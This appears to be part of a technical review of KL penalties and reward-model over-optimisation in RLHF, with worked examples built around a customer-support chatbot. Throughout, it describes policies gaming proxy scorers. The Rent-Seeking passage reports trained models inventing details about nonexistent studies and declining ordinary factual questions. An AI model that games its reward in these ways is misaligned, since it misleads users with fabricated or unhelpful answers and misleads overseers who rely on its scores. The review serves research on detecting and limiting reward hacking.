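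An estimate of the KL penalty can be correct on average even when its gradient, which determines how the model changes, is not. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways to apply the penalty. Only the log-ratio in the reward, as in PPO, gave the correct gradient on average. The same log-ratio in the loss had an average gradient of zero, so it imposed no penalty on average, and it sometimes made training unstable. GRPO's estimate was stable in the loss despite its biased gradient, but training collapsed when it was used in the reward. Models trained with the correct gradient did better both on mathematics problems like those in training and on other subjects. The experiments used checkable answers instead of a learned scorer, so they show how to implement the penalty but don't test its effect on reward hacking.

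GRPO also has a different optimum. Vojnovic and Yun (2025) show in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that its usual penalty behaves like a divergence measured in the opposite direction, from the reference policy to the trained one. The optimal policy still favours replies with higher scores, but it does not multiply their probabilities by e^(r/λ). They add that at a common default of λ = 0.04, the scores may largely determine which replies the policy favours.

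With two replies per group, dividing by the standard deviation also gives the higher-scoring reply an advantage of 1 and the other −1, whatever the gap between their empathy scores, so one absurdly high score can't dominate. But if all the replies to a message score almost the same, the division magnifies small differences that may be only noise. With a standard deviation of 0.1, a λ of 0.04 is equivalent to 0.004 in the scorer's units.

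### How much quality a divergence budget can buy

Instead of fixing λ, a developer can set a divergence budget K and ask how much true quality could improve within it. Assume that the quality X of the reference policy's replies is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The identity above holds for any reward, so we can apply it to X − μ, the amount by which a reply beats the average. Because the divergence from π* is never negative,

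$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[X]-\mu \;\le\; \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \lambda \ln \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[e^{(X-\mu)/\lambda}\big]$$

The divergence is at most K. For a normal distribution, the expectation on the right is e^(σ²/2λ²). This gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[X]-\mu \;\le\; \lambda K + \frac{\sigma^2}{2\lambda}$$

This is true for every positive λ, and the limit is tightest when λ = σ/√(2K). Both terms then equal σ√(K/2), so their sum is σ√(2K). Aouad and colleagues use essentially this argument in a broader result that also accounts for the amount of preference data.

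If σ is one point on a rating scale, a divergence of 2 nats allows an improvement of at most two points, and 8 nats allows at most four. Doubling the possible gain takes four times the divergence. This maximum is attainable when quality is normally distributed, because reweighting by e^(X/λ) raises the mean by σ²/λ at a divergence of K = σ²/(2λ²) nats, so the gain is exactly σ√(2K). The same calculation applies to a scorer whose scores are normally distributed, which offers one explanation for why the average score grew roughly with the square root of the divergence, a pattern that Korbak and colleagues left unexplained.

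The bound is the largest quality gain possible within a given KL budget, and training on the proxy may fall well short of it. In the earlier example with independent normal noise, where quality had variance 1 and noise had variance 0.5, the chatbot gets about 82% of the maximum gain at any budget. In the three-reply example, lowering λ from 1 to 0.5 increases the divergence from 0.30 to 2.19 nats and makes quality much worse.

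Because a normal distribution is symmetrical, the same proof applied to −X shows that quality can't fall by more than σ√(2K) either. This guarantee against harm needs no assumptions about the scorer, but it is weak at larger budgets, since 8 nats would allow a fall of four standard deviations. The bound would also no longer hold if quality had a much longer lower tail than a normal distribution, as it may if the reference policy very occasionally gives disastrous advice.

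### When scorer errors have heavy tails

Heavy tails in the scorer's errors can make a small KL divergence almost useless as a guarantee of true quality. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as true quality plus an error. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of a value above t eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−at) with a > 0. A normal distribution is light-tailed.

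"Catastrophic Goodhart" proves that if the reference policy's scores are heavy-tailed, some policy has an average score as high as you like and a KL divergence from the reference policy as close to zero as you like. Such a policy leaves nearly all replies alone and makes a few extreme ones more common. Suppose the chance that a reference reply scores above t is 1/t³, so that one reply in a billion scores above 1,000. A policy that draws 1% of its replies from that group raises its average score by at least about ten points, with a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats. A policy that instead draws one reply in 10,000 from those scoring above 100,000 also gains at least about ten points, but its divergence is only about 0.0024 nats. If scores are normal with a standard deviation of 1, a ten-point gain requires at least 50 nats.

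If true quality is light-tailed, its average can barely change when the divergence is almost zero. The extra score is then nearly all error, and the chatbot is no better than before training. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. The proof applies to language models because they build text one token at a time and the score depends only on the finished text. The result doesn't require errors to be independent of quality. It shows that the penalty wouldn't rule out such a policy, but not that training will find one.

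For light-tailed errors, they give a more reassuring theorem, which says that expected quality at the optimum grows without limit as λ approaches zero. This requires errors to be independent of quality, and quality to have no upper limit. The weight e^((X+Z)/λ) is the product of e^(X/λ) and e^(Z/λ), so if quality X and error Z are independent, the reweighting changes the distribution of quality exactly as it would if the scorer made no errors. The errors add to the KL divergence but don't make the replies worse. The three-reply example lacks this protection because its errors are 0, 0 and +4, and the +4 belongs to the worst reply.

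A scorer can give its highest scores to middling replies even if its errors average zero at every level of quality. Suppose it judges excellent and terrible replies perfectly but makes large random errors on middling ones. The highest scores then go to middling replies that it happened to overrate by a lot.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model and used Starling to score another 16,000 texts written by a Llama chatbot. Starling's scores for the chatbot texts were roughly normal, as were the smaller model's scores for random tokens. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for token sequences with unusually high Starling scores. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average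 of 0.33, but the chatbot was so unlikely to write it that using it in 1% of replies would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02.

These measurements suggest that catastrophic Goodhart is unlikely with scorers of this kind, although the search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs and neither model was an empathy scorer. A scale with fixed limits, such as the 0-to-6 empathy scale, can't have heavy tails. Ordinary over-optimisation can still happen, as it does with three replies whose scores all lie between 0 and 3. Kwa and colleagues note that light-tailed, independent errors would not have produced the decline that Gao's group found. They suspect the errors in such scorers depend on quality, and conclude that the penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

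### A guarantee based on correlation

*Correlated Proxies*, by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, gives a guarantee that holds even when errors depend on quality. The three-reply scorer meets the paper's definition of a good proxy, described earlier, because its correlation with quality under the reference policy is 0.69. Training at λ = 0.5 is then reward hacking, but training at λ = 1 is not, because quality is 0.36, above the reference level of 0.29.

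Their theorem replaces KL with chi-squared divergence, which for a single message is

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \frac{\pi(y|x)^2}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} - 1$$

Let c be the correlation between the proxy and true reward under the reference policy. Let G be the improvement in true reward and G̃ the improvement in proxy reward, each divided by its standard deviation under that policy. Then

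$$G \;\ge\; \frac{1}{c}\Big(\tilde{G} - \sqrt{(1-c^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

The three-reply example shows how tight this can be.

| λ | KL | Chi-squared | Guaranteed change in quality | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.13 | at least +0.06 | +0.08 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 1.38 | at least +0.07 | +0.07 |
| 0.5 | 2.19 | 33.1 | at least −0.61 | −0.55 |

Chi-squared divergence rises much more than KL when C grows from 1% to 58% of replies. KL weighs each reply by the logarithm of how much more common it has become, while chi-squared uses the ratio itself, which is 58 for C. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore suggest maximising the expected score minus a multiple of the square root of chi-squared. The multiple is the standard deviation of the scores times √(1 − c²), so a scorer that correlates better with quality needs a smaller penalty. This guarantees that the result won't be worse than the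 reference policy, though it may not be any better.

A developer has to know the correlation to use this rule, and rare errors are easy to miss. If people judge 100 replies sampled from the reference policy, there is a 37% chance that none of them is reply C. If the sample contains only A and B, the scorer looks perfect, so the estimated correlation is 1 and the recommended penalty is zero. Training with no penalty would then produce a chatbot that always gives reply C.

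In an experiment with language models, Laidlaw and colleagues used a large reward model as the gold reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The base policy scored 16.37 on the gold reward. Training without a penalty reduced that to 9.16, while the best KL penalty gave 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty 16.94. Using either penalty mattered far more than the choice between them, since the difference of 0.13 is about half the standard deviation across KL runs (0.27). Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best penalty strength for each method using the gold reward, which a developer of a support chatbot wouldn't have.

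Standard RLHF compares the trained and base policies' choices at each step, whereas the theorem compares how often they reach each situation. These comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot trained on single replies, but they can differ over a conversation. If a chatbot becomes slightly more likely to ask about feelings at each turn, many customers could never reach the refund. In a simulation of insulin dosing, policies that stayed close to the base policy at each step still led to very different glucose levels. The best KL penalty on individual actions failed to improve on the base policy, while penalising differences in the situations reached did improve on it. The task was medical and simulated, but the result suggests that a per-token penalty may be less protective once developers train on whole support conversations.

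### Rare conversations

Developers normally monitor the average divergence over messages. If one message in 1,000 comes from a person in crisis and the chatbot's replies to all other messages stay the same, a divergence of 10 nats on the crisis messages gives an average of 0.01 nats. When a chatbot always gives the same reply to a message, the divergence is the natural logarithm of one over that reply's reference probability. A divergence of 10 nats is therefore enough for the chatbot to always give a reply that the reference policy gave once in 22,000 times.

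If quality is normally distributed, an average KL divergence of at most 0.01 nats limits the average loss of quality to 0.14 standard deviations. For crisis messages alone, which are one in a thousand, the limit is about 4.5 standard deviations. Average ratings would also barely change, since a fall of five points out of ten on these messages lowers the overall average by only 0.005.

The optimum applies the same λ to every message separately, so the policy moves furthest on messages where the scores of likely replies differ most. If the labelled comparisons included few crisis messages, the scorer had little chance to learn what a good reply to one looks like, and some of the score differences between those replies may be mistakes. The developer can look for this by reporting divergence and human ratings separately for crisis messages.

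A small average KL divergence can also hide rare replies to a common message. If the chatbot gives a particular harmful reply 1% of the time, and the reference policy gave it once in a million times, the change adds only about 0.08 nats of KL divergence for that message. Kwa and colleagues give an approximation in which the divergence added by such a change is roughly proportional to how often the chatbot gives the reply. The chi-squared divergence is about 100, so it would reveal the change if the developer's sample included that reply.

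### Training recipes without the penalty

Several recipes from 2025 drop the KL penalty. They mostly train models to solve mathematics and programming problems, and their reasons depend heavily on that setting. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain that the penalty keeps a policy near the replies on which a learned reward model is accurate. A rule that checks whether the final answer is correct doesn't become less accurate as the policy moves away, so they removed the penalty. The same argument supports keeping the penalty when the reward is a learned empathy score.

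*DAPO* (2025), a system for training reasoning models, gives a different reason for dropping the KL penalty: a model that learns long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point, so restricting the distance makes little sense. To avoid reward hacking, it also checks final answers instead of using a learned reward model. *Magistral* (2025) adds that the policy diverges substantially even with the penalty, and that running a copy of the reference model takes too much compute. Dropping the penalty would also save compute when training a support chatbot, but such a model is less likely to need to move far, because after fine-tuning it can already write polite, relevant replies.

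*Olmo 3* (2025) is closer to the support setting because its reinforcement learning data include general chat as well as mathematics. It removed the penalty and found that this caused neither over-optimisation nor unstable training. This is evidence that training on a mix of tasks can work without a penalty, but it doesn't test a chatbot trained mainly against a frozen empathy scorer. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) varies the strength of the penalty by domain, because it found that mathematics can benefit from a weak penalty or none.

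Some evidence also supports keeping the penalty in tasks other than mathematics. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a language model to judge replies. When the penalty was too small, the judge tended to collapse on some parts of the benchmarks, including chat and harmlessness. The result applies only indirectly to a support chatbot, because the model was learning to grade replies rather than write them.

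Other training methods keep a penalty but change the reference policy. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) studies training that resets the reference to the current policy at each round. With a frozen scorer, this weakens the original restriction. Each round multiplies the probabilities by another factor of e^(r/λ), so four complete rounds at λ = 2 produce the same policy as one at λ = 0.5. In the three-reply example, no round moves the policy more than 0.17 nats from where that round began, but after the fourth, 58% of the replies are stacked sympathy and mean quality is −0.26.

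## Synthetic experiments: how true quality changes with divergence

In theory, true quality can keep rising, level off or fall as a policy moves away from its reference, depending on the scorer's errors. Testing which happens requires measuring quality at many points in a run, which is expensive with human ratings. If two versions of a chatbot differ by 0.05 standard deviations in quality, a researcher needs about 6,300 rated replies from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Gao and colleagues avoided this cost by using a large reward model in place of human judges. Most later measurements of over-optimisation build on the curves they published in 2022.

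### A reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues worked in the same setting as InstructGPT, in which a policy gives single replies to many kinds of written instruction. Their gold judge was the 6-billion-parameter reward model that Ouyang's group had trained on human comparisons. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies, always marking the higher-scoring reply as preferred. They held out 10% of these comparisons for validation and used the rest to train proxy scorers with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The policy in most experiments had 1.2 billion parameters.

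They then optimised the policy against each proxy, using best-of-n sampling or PPO, and recorded the proxy and gold scores throughout. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to have a variance of 1. A gold score of 1 is therefore one standard deviation above the starting average.

One sample question was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. When a 12-million-parameter scorer ranked 10 replies, the top one was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. When it ranked 100, the top one described a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. Scores on single questions are erratic, so the published curves average over many questions.

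### What a nat of divergence means for best-of-n

The curves measure distance with d, the square root of the KL divergence. For small changes, KL grows with the square of the change, so d grows in proportion to the change itself. If a chatbot goes from opening 50% of its replies with an apology to 51%, the divergence is 0.0002 nats. If it goes to 52%, the divergence is 0.0008 nats, four times as much for twice the change, while d only doubles.

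Best-of-n sampling leaves the model alone, but it changes which replies customers see, so it also has a divergence from the reference policy. Gao and colleagues calculated it with a standard formula:

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{bon}} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

To see where this comes from, rank all the replies that the reference policy could give by their scores, and let u be the share of replies that a given reply matches or beats. For a random reply, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n replies has u below t only if all n replies do, which happens with probability tⁿ. Its density is therefore nuⁿ⁻¹, compared with 1 for a random reply, and the divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio:

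$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ln (n u^{n-1})\big] = \ln n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\ln u] = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The last step uses the fact that ln u averages −1/n for the best of n. The result doesn't depend on the scores, so choosing the best of 100 replies gives a divergence of about 3.6 nats whether the scorer measures empathy, length or nothing meaningful.

The derivation treats replies as a continuum, with no ties and no reply that comes up often. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that in general the formula gives only an upper bound on the divergence. In their example, a model has two equally likely answers and the scorer prefers one. Even if selection always returns the preferred answer, the true divergence is only ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when the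 most likely reply has a probability far below 1/n². Support replies of several sentences usually meet that condition, but a stock one-line acknowledgement may not.

### The two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues found that gold reward followed a different curve for each method:

$$R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The values of α and β depend on the method and the scorer. Roughly, α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly the decline offsets that rise. Gao and colleagues attribute the β term mostly to extremal Goodhart errors. If β were zero, gold reward would rise in a straight line with d, as it does when the scorer's only errors are independent normal noise.

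Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so

$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R^* = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β ln d − β. Setting this to zero gives ln d = α/β − 1, so

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R^* = \beta\, e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$$

To put numbers on the best-of-n curve, take α = 1 and β = 0.2. (These values are illustrative and do not come from the paper.)

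| Replies drawn (n) | KL (nats) | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 4.02 | 2.00 | 1.20 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 22,000 | 9.00 | 3.00 | 1.20 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 196 billion | 25.00 | 5.00 | 0 |

Quality peaks at 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 replies per message, and falls back to its starting level at 25 nats, or about 196 billion replies. Nobody will draw that many, so a developer with this curve would never see best-of-n do worse than the starting policy. The curve is also very flat near its peak, so drawing 150 replies gives almost the same quality as drawing 22,000 and takes much less computing.

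Reinforcement learning can go much further along its curve. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, again chosen only for illustration, the peak is at d = e^1.5, which corresponds to about 20 nats, and the gain disappears at about 148 nats. The position of this peak is very sensitive to the coefficients because they appear in an exponent. If β were 10% lower, the peak would move from 20 nats to 35. On the best-of-n curve, the same change would move it only from 6.25 to 7.7. A developer who estimates α and β from a few noisy measurements could be badly wrong about when to stop a reinforcement learning run.

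Gao and colleagues chose both formulas because the formulas fitted the data, and did not derive them from theory. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. Replacing ln d with ln(1 + d) fixed the slope, but the new formula predicted later results substantially worse. Gao and colleagues also tried a power law, d(α − βd^γ), but it needed an extra coefficient, and its best fits had small values of γ, for which it looks much like the logarithmic formula.

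The researchers chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. It then accurately predicted the gold scores in an experiment with up to 60,000 replies, or about 10 nats. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the curve to the early part of each run and checked it against the rest. This is weaker evidence because they had already seen complete runs when they chose the formula.

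They couldn't find a good formula for the proxy score. It grew roughly in line with d at large distances, but their fits consistently underestimated it. This matters in practice because the proxy score is the one a developer can watch for free. It keeps rising past the peak in gold reward, and the shape of its curve doesn't show where that peak is.

### Larger scorers and larger policies

Larger scorers were harder to over-optimise. With the policy and the amount of data fixed, α and β for best-of-n changed smoothly with the scorer's size, roughly with the logarithm of its parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted every scorer, and only β changed, falling as scorers grew. The formula then implies that all the scorers produce the same gold reward at 1 nat, where ln d is zero, and that their curves separate after that. A small scorer may therefore look as good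 as a large one in a short trial run but fail much sooner in a long one.

The size of the policy mattered less. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, using scorers of 12 million and 3 billion parameters. The larger policy started with better replies and gained less from optimisation. Gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence for both policies, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same, so the larger policy did not seem to exploit the scorer's weaknesses sooner. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

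### Why KL can't compare methods

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to achieve the same improvement and to over-optimise. Best-of-n stays close to the reference policy because every reply it returns is sampled from that policy, and its divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each update starts from the policy the last one produced, so the changes build up. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

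Much of that movement may be unrelated to quality. If the reference policy opens half its replies with "Hi" and half with "Hello", and the trained policy always writes "Hello", this change alone adds 0.69 nats, slightly more than choosing the best of four replies would. Customers are no better or worse off. Best-of-n never adds divergence in this way unless the greeting affects the score. Quality can also change a lot with little divergence, as with the rare harmful replies described earlier.

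Gao and colleagues conclude that KL works as a measure of optimisation within one method but should not be used to compare methods. A support team that found its best results at a KL of 6 nats with best-of-n has learned almost nothing about where to stop PPO. The proxy score gives a better comparison. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the two methods looked much more alike. PPO at first needed a larger rise in proxy score to reach the same gold score, but it later reached a higher peak.

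### The KL penalty acted like early stopping

Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. In a separate experiment with a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and a scorer of the same size, they varied the penalty's strength. Policies that had moved the same distance from their starting point had the same gold score, whether they were trained with a strong penalty or none. The penalty only made the run settle sooner, much like early stopping.

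The penalty can still be useful if it makes a run settle before the peak, because an unpenalised run that nobody stops may go past the peak and lose quality. Gao and colleagues did not find that the penalty gave any extra quality at the same distance. The large difference between penalised and unpenalised training in the *Correlated Proxies* experiment, described earlier, is compatible with this result, because stopping the unpenalised run in time might have worked just as well.

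The penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence. Theory predicts this, because the optimum of the penalised objective has the highest proxy reward available at its distance from the reference. But gold reward didn't rise with it, so the gap between the two scores widened. A developer who compared a penalised and an unpenalised run at 20 nats by their proxy scores would prefer the penalised one, even though its gold reward was no higher.

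Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters (the settings of the training algorithm), most of which they left at their defaults. They also observed less over-optimisation with PPO's built-in limit on each update than with an explicit KL penalty, and did not know why.

Other restraints may work better than the KL penalty. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cite Gao's result as a reason to doubt that penalty. They penalised large training gradients instead, to steer the policy away from narrow peaks in the score, where they expected the scorer to be less accurate. Their policies won more comparisons judged by a GPT model than policies trained with a KL penalty.

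### Training directly on preferences

Some developers skip the separate scorer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which links each reply's score to its probability: apart from a term that is the same for every reply to a message, r = λ ln(π/π_ref). Putting this into the Bradley-Terry model gives a loss that a developer can minimise directly on labelled pairs:

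$$-\ln \sigma\!\left(\lambda \ln\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \lambda \ln\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

Here y_w is the preferred reply, y_l is the rejected one, and σ is the logistic function that turns a difference in scores into a probability. The chatbot acts as its own scorer and writes no new replies during training, so it never queries a frozen scorer on unfamiliar text. One might hope this would prevent over-optimisation.

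It did not in the experiments that Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) report in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia language models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which differ from it only in the shape of the loss. They tried seven values of λ for each combination of model size and method. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset, and each model's win rate served as its gold reward.

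Win rates rose and then fell as divergence grew, for all three methods. Runs with a weak penalty did best after only a quarter of the data, and further training made the summaries worse while divergence kept increasing. A developer who trains for one full pass through the data, as many do, could miss the best version of the model.

IPO over-optimised less than the other methods, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. The smallest model began to decline almost immediately. This differs from Gao's finding that policy size barely mattered. However, a larger DPO model is also a larger scorer, and Gao's group found that larger scorers were more robust.

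Rafailov and colleagues fitted Gao's reinforcement learning formula to the win rates, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. But a quadratic curve in d, which is the form of Gao's best-of-n formula, did about equally well. Their data therefore support a rise and fall in win rate but can't show which of the two formulas describes it.

They also tested a correction for length, meant to stop the model from favouring long summaries. It did not remove the decline and may have made it worse. The accuracy with which a DPO model ranked pairs by its own implied scores had little or no relation to its win rate, so a developer can't use that accuracy to find the best checkpoint.

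Their explanation is that the labelled pairs leave most of the policy undetermined. If two labellers disagree about which of two replies to the refund message is better, A or B, and the reference policy gives A and B equally often, the loss is lowest whenever the trained policy also gives them equally often. A policy that gives each of them half the time achieves this, and so does one that gives each 1% of the time and a reply nobody has labelled the other 98%. In a small artificial environment, Rafailov and colleagues found that all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences absent from the training data.

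They saw similar declines when they trained a different model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. That dataset is closer to customer support than Reddit summaries are.

### Later experiments, and one without a collapse

The pattern still appears in best-of-n experiments with newer models, though not with every scorer. *APLOT* (2025) tested several scorers on 300 unfamiliar prompts, with a 27-billion-parameter reward model as the gold judge. Some levelled off or declined after only 2 nats, or about 19 replies per message. The paper's proposed scorer kept improving throughout. Aouad and colleagues rebuilt Gao's design in 2026 with a 70-billion-parameter gold judge and up to 8,192 replies per prompt, mainly to study the effect of the amount of preference data.

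Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) report the clearest exception in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. They trained scorers and policies of 1 to 2 billion parameters from three model families, and used the average of two 8-billion-parameter reward models as the gold score. The gold score did not decline under best-of-n sampling with up to 256 replies. That is a divergence of only about 4.5 nats, so the experiment would have missed a peak at higher divergence, like the one in the worked example.

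They then ran reinforcement learning for 600 steps with a KL penalty of λ = 0.005. The policies moved between 112 and 261 nats from the reference, and best-of-n would need more than 10⁴⁹ replies to move that far. Proxy reward rose steadily. Gold reward stopped improving but did not collapse, ending training at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. By then, between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy reward had no matching gain in gold reward.

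Wang and colleagues credit the KL penalty with preventing a collapse, but their evidence is thin. In a run with a weaker penalty (λ = 0.001), gold reward fell by 0.067 standard deviations after its peak, compared with at most 0.007 at λ = 0.01 and 0.05. However, the fall ranged from 0 to 0.10 across runs at the standard setting, so the difference could be chance. Their explanation is still consistent with Gao's result, since a penalty that makes a run settle early would also make its gold reward level off.

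A flat average can hide large changes in behaviour. Wang and colleagues trained policies against one scorer that rewarded confident detail and another that rewarded signs of diligence, and in both cases the average gold reward on general prompts levelled off. When asked about studies, laws and companies that don't exist, the policies trained for confident detail invented details in 97% to 100% of cases, compared with 83% to 95% before reinforcement learning. The policies trained for signs of diligence left 67% to 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, usually explaining how the user could look the answer up. A support chatbot with the first habit would make up a refund date, and one with the second would tell the customer to contact the bank.

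In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories, using an online form of DPO in which a judge compares fresh pairs of replies from the current policy. The judges were language models that gave their verdicts in text, and a 32-billion-parameter model served as gold. Weakening the penalty from λ = 0.1 to 0.002 raised the best gold rating from 357 to 1,122 on a scale computed from pairwise wins. They logged divergences of only 0.06 and 0.89 at those two peaks, although they caution that these values are smoothed. The result need not contradict over-optimisation, because the runs may have stayed on the rising side of the curve, where moving further helps.

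Other runs in the same study did decline. The researchers compared judges that reasoned before giving a verdict with judges that answered at once. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of story pairs, but the policy trained by the answer-only judge reached a higher peak in seven of eight matched comparisons. Policies trained by reasoning judges also lost more after the peak, an average of 130 rating points by the end of the run, compared with 60 for policies trained by answer-only judges. The two kinds of judge were also trained by different methods, so the experiment can't show that reasoning caused the difference.

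With reasoning judges, larger policies peaked sooner. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 130 and the 4-billion one at about step 320, while the two smallest were still near their best when the recorded run ended at about step 460. This seems to contradict Gao's finding on policy size, but Raychev and colleagues counted training steps, whereas Gao's group measured divergence. A larger policy might need fewer steps to reach the divergence at which quality starts to fall. Either way, if a developer stops training after a fixed number of steps, a number that suits a small chatbot may be too high for a larger one.

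### What a gold model can't show about empathy

Gold models are also imperfect scorers. In the riddle example, the best of 30,000 replies was about a pothole, and the gold model gave it 0.55, more than the 0.48 it gave to "A sponge". The gold models in other studies disagree with people fairly often. The one in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) matched human preferences on 75.2% of validation pairs, and Raychev's matched the ranking implied by Reddit votes on 79%. Both figures are for ordinary text, but as a policy moves away from its reference, its replies become unfamiliar to the gold model as well as to the proxy.

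Gao and colleagues note that their design measures only how far the proxy departs from the gold model. It leaves out another source of over-optimisation, the gap between the labels and what people actually want. They also warn that reward models may make correlated errors. If both models overrate long strings of sympathetic sentences, the gold curve will keep rising after customers start to find the replies tiresome, and the measured peak will come later than the true one.

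In one of Raychev's pairings of policy and judge, 94% of the stories from the checkpoint that the gold model rated highest opened with the same line. A human reader would notice the repetition by the third story, but a judge that sees one pair at a time can't. The same weakness would matter for empathy, because a phrase such as "that must be so hard" can sound caring once but mechanical after a customer has read it in every reply. When a different language model compared the best outputs from the two kinds of judge, it chose the apparent winner in only 42 of 80 comparisons, close to even.

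Using several judges helps somewhat. Wang and colleagues checked their gold score against judges from another model family, whose judgements matched it on about 86% of pairs. But agreement among language models can't show that a person in distress would feel understood, and none of these experiments involved asking such a person.

The synthetic labels also remove legitimate disagreement between customers, which is central to empathy. In every pair, Gao and colleagues labelled the reply with the higher gold score as the winner. A single gold score cannot represent two customers who disagree about the same reply and are both right.

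The numbers from these studies therefore don't apply to an empathy scorer. To find where quality peaks, a developer would have to collect ratings from people like the chatbot's users at several distances from the reference policy, then fit α and β to those ratings.

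## Synthetic experiments: how preference data limits useful optimisation

A scorer that has learned from more comparisons should withstand more optimisation before quality falls. Gao and colleagues confirmed this in 2022, but they found no clean rule for how the coefficients α and β of their curves change with the amount of data. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues proposed a rule for the quality gain itself. If a developer has M comparisons and a divergence budget of K nats, the expected gain in true quality over the reference policy is at most

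$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of quality among replies, and p is the share of possible replies that are relevant to a given message. With plenty of data, the formula reduces to the σ√(2K) bound from the section on the KL penalty. With little data, increasing the budget beyond ln(1 + 2pM) nats doesn't raise the ceiling.

### Where the data term comes from

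The model starts with a large pool of possible replies. The quality of each reply is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each reply is relevant to a given message with probability p. For example, "Your refund will arrive on Thursday" is relevant to a message about a late refund but not to one about a forgotten password. Labellers compare M pairs of replies, chosen without knowledge of their quality, and the chatbot uses the labels to pick a relevant reply.

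M comparisons involve at most 2M different replies. The labels contain no information about any other reply, so its expected quality is still μ and choosing it gains nothing on average. Of the labelled replies, an average of at most 2pM are relevant to the message. At best, the chatbot knows the exact quality of each of these and chooses the best one, or an unlabelled reply if they are all below μ. The gain from this ideal choice, Z, is the largest of zero and the values R − μ, where R is the quality of a relevant labelled reply.

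For any positive number t, e^(tZ) is the largest of 1 and the values e^(t(R−μ)), so it can't exceed their sum. For a normal distribution, e^(t(R−μ)) averages e^(t²σ²/2). Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[e^{tZ}] \;\le\; 1 + 2pM\exp\!\Big(\frac{t^2\sigma^2}{2}\Big)$$

The exponential on the right is at least 1, so the whole right-hand side is at most (1 + 2pM) times that exponential.

The exponential function curves upwards, so e^(tE[Z]) is at most E[e^(tZ)] (Jensen's inequality). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

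$$\mathbb{E}[Z] \;\le\; \frac{\ln(1+2pM)}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

This has the same form as the divergence bound, with ln(1+2pM) in place of K, so choosing the best t gives σ√(2 ln(1+2pM)). The logarithm appears because very good replies are rare in a normal distribution, so a developer must examine many more candidates to find one slightly better than the best so far.

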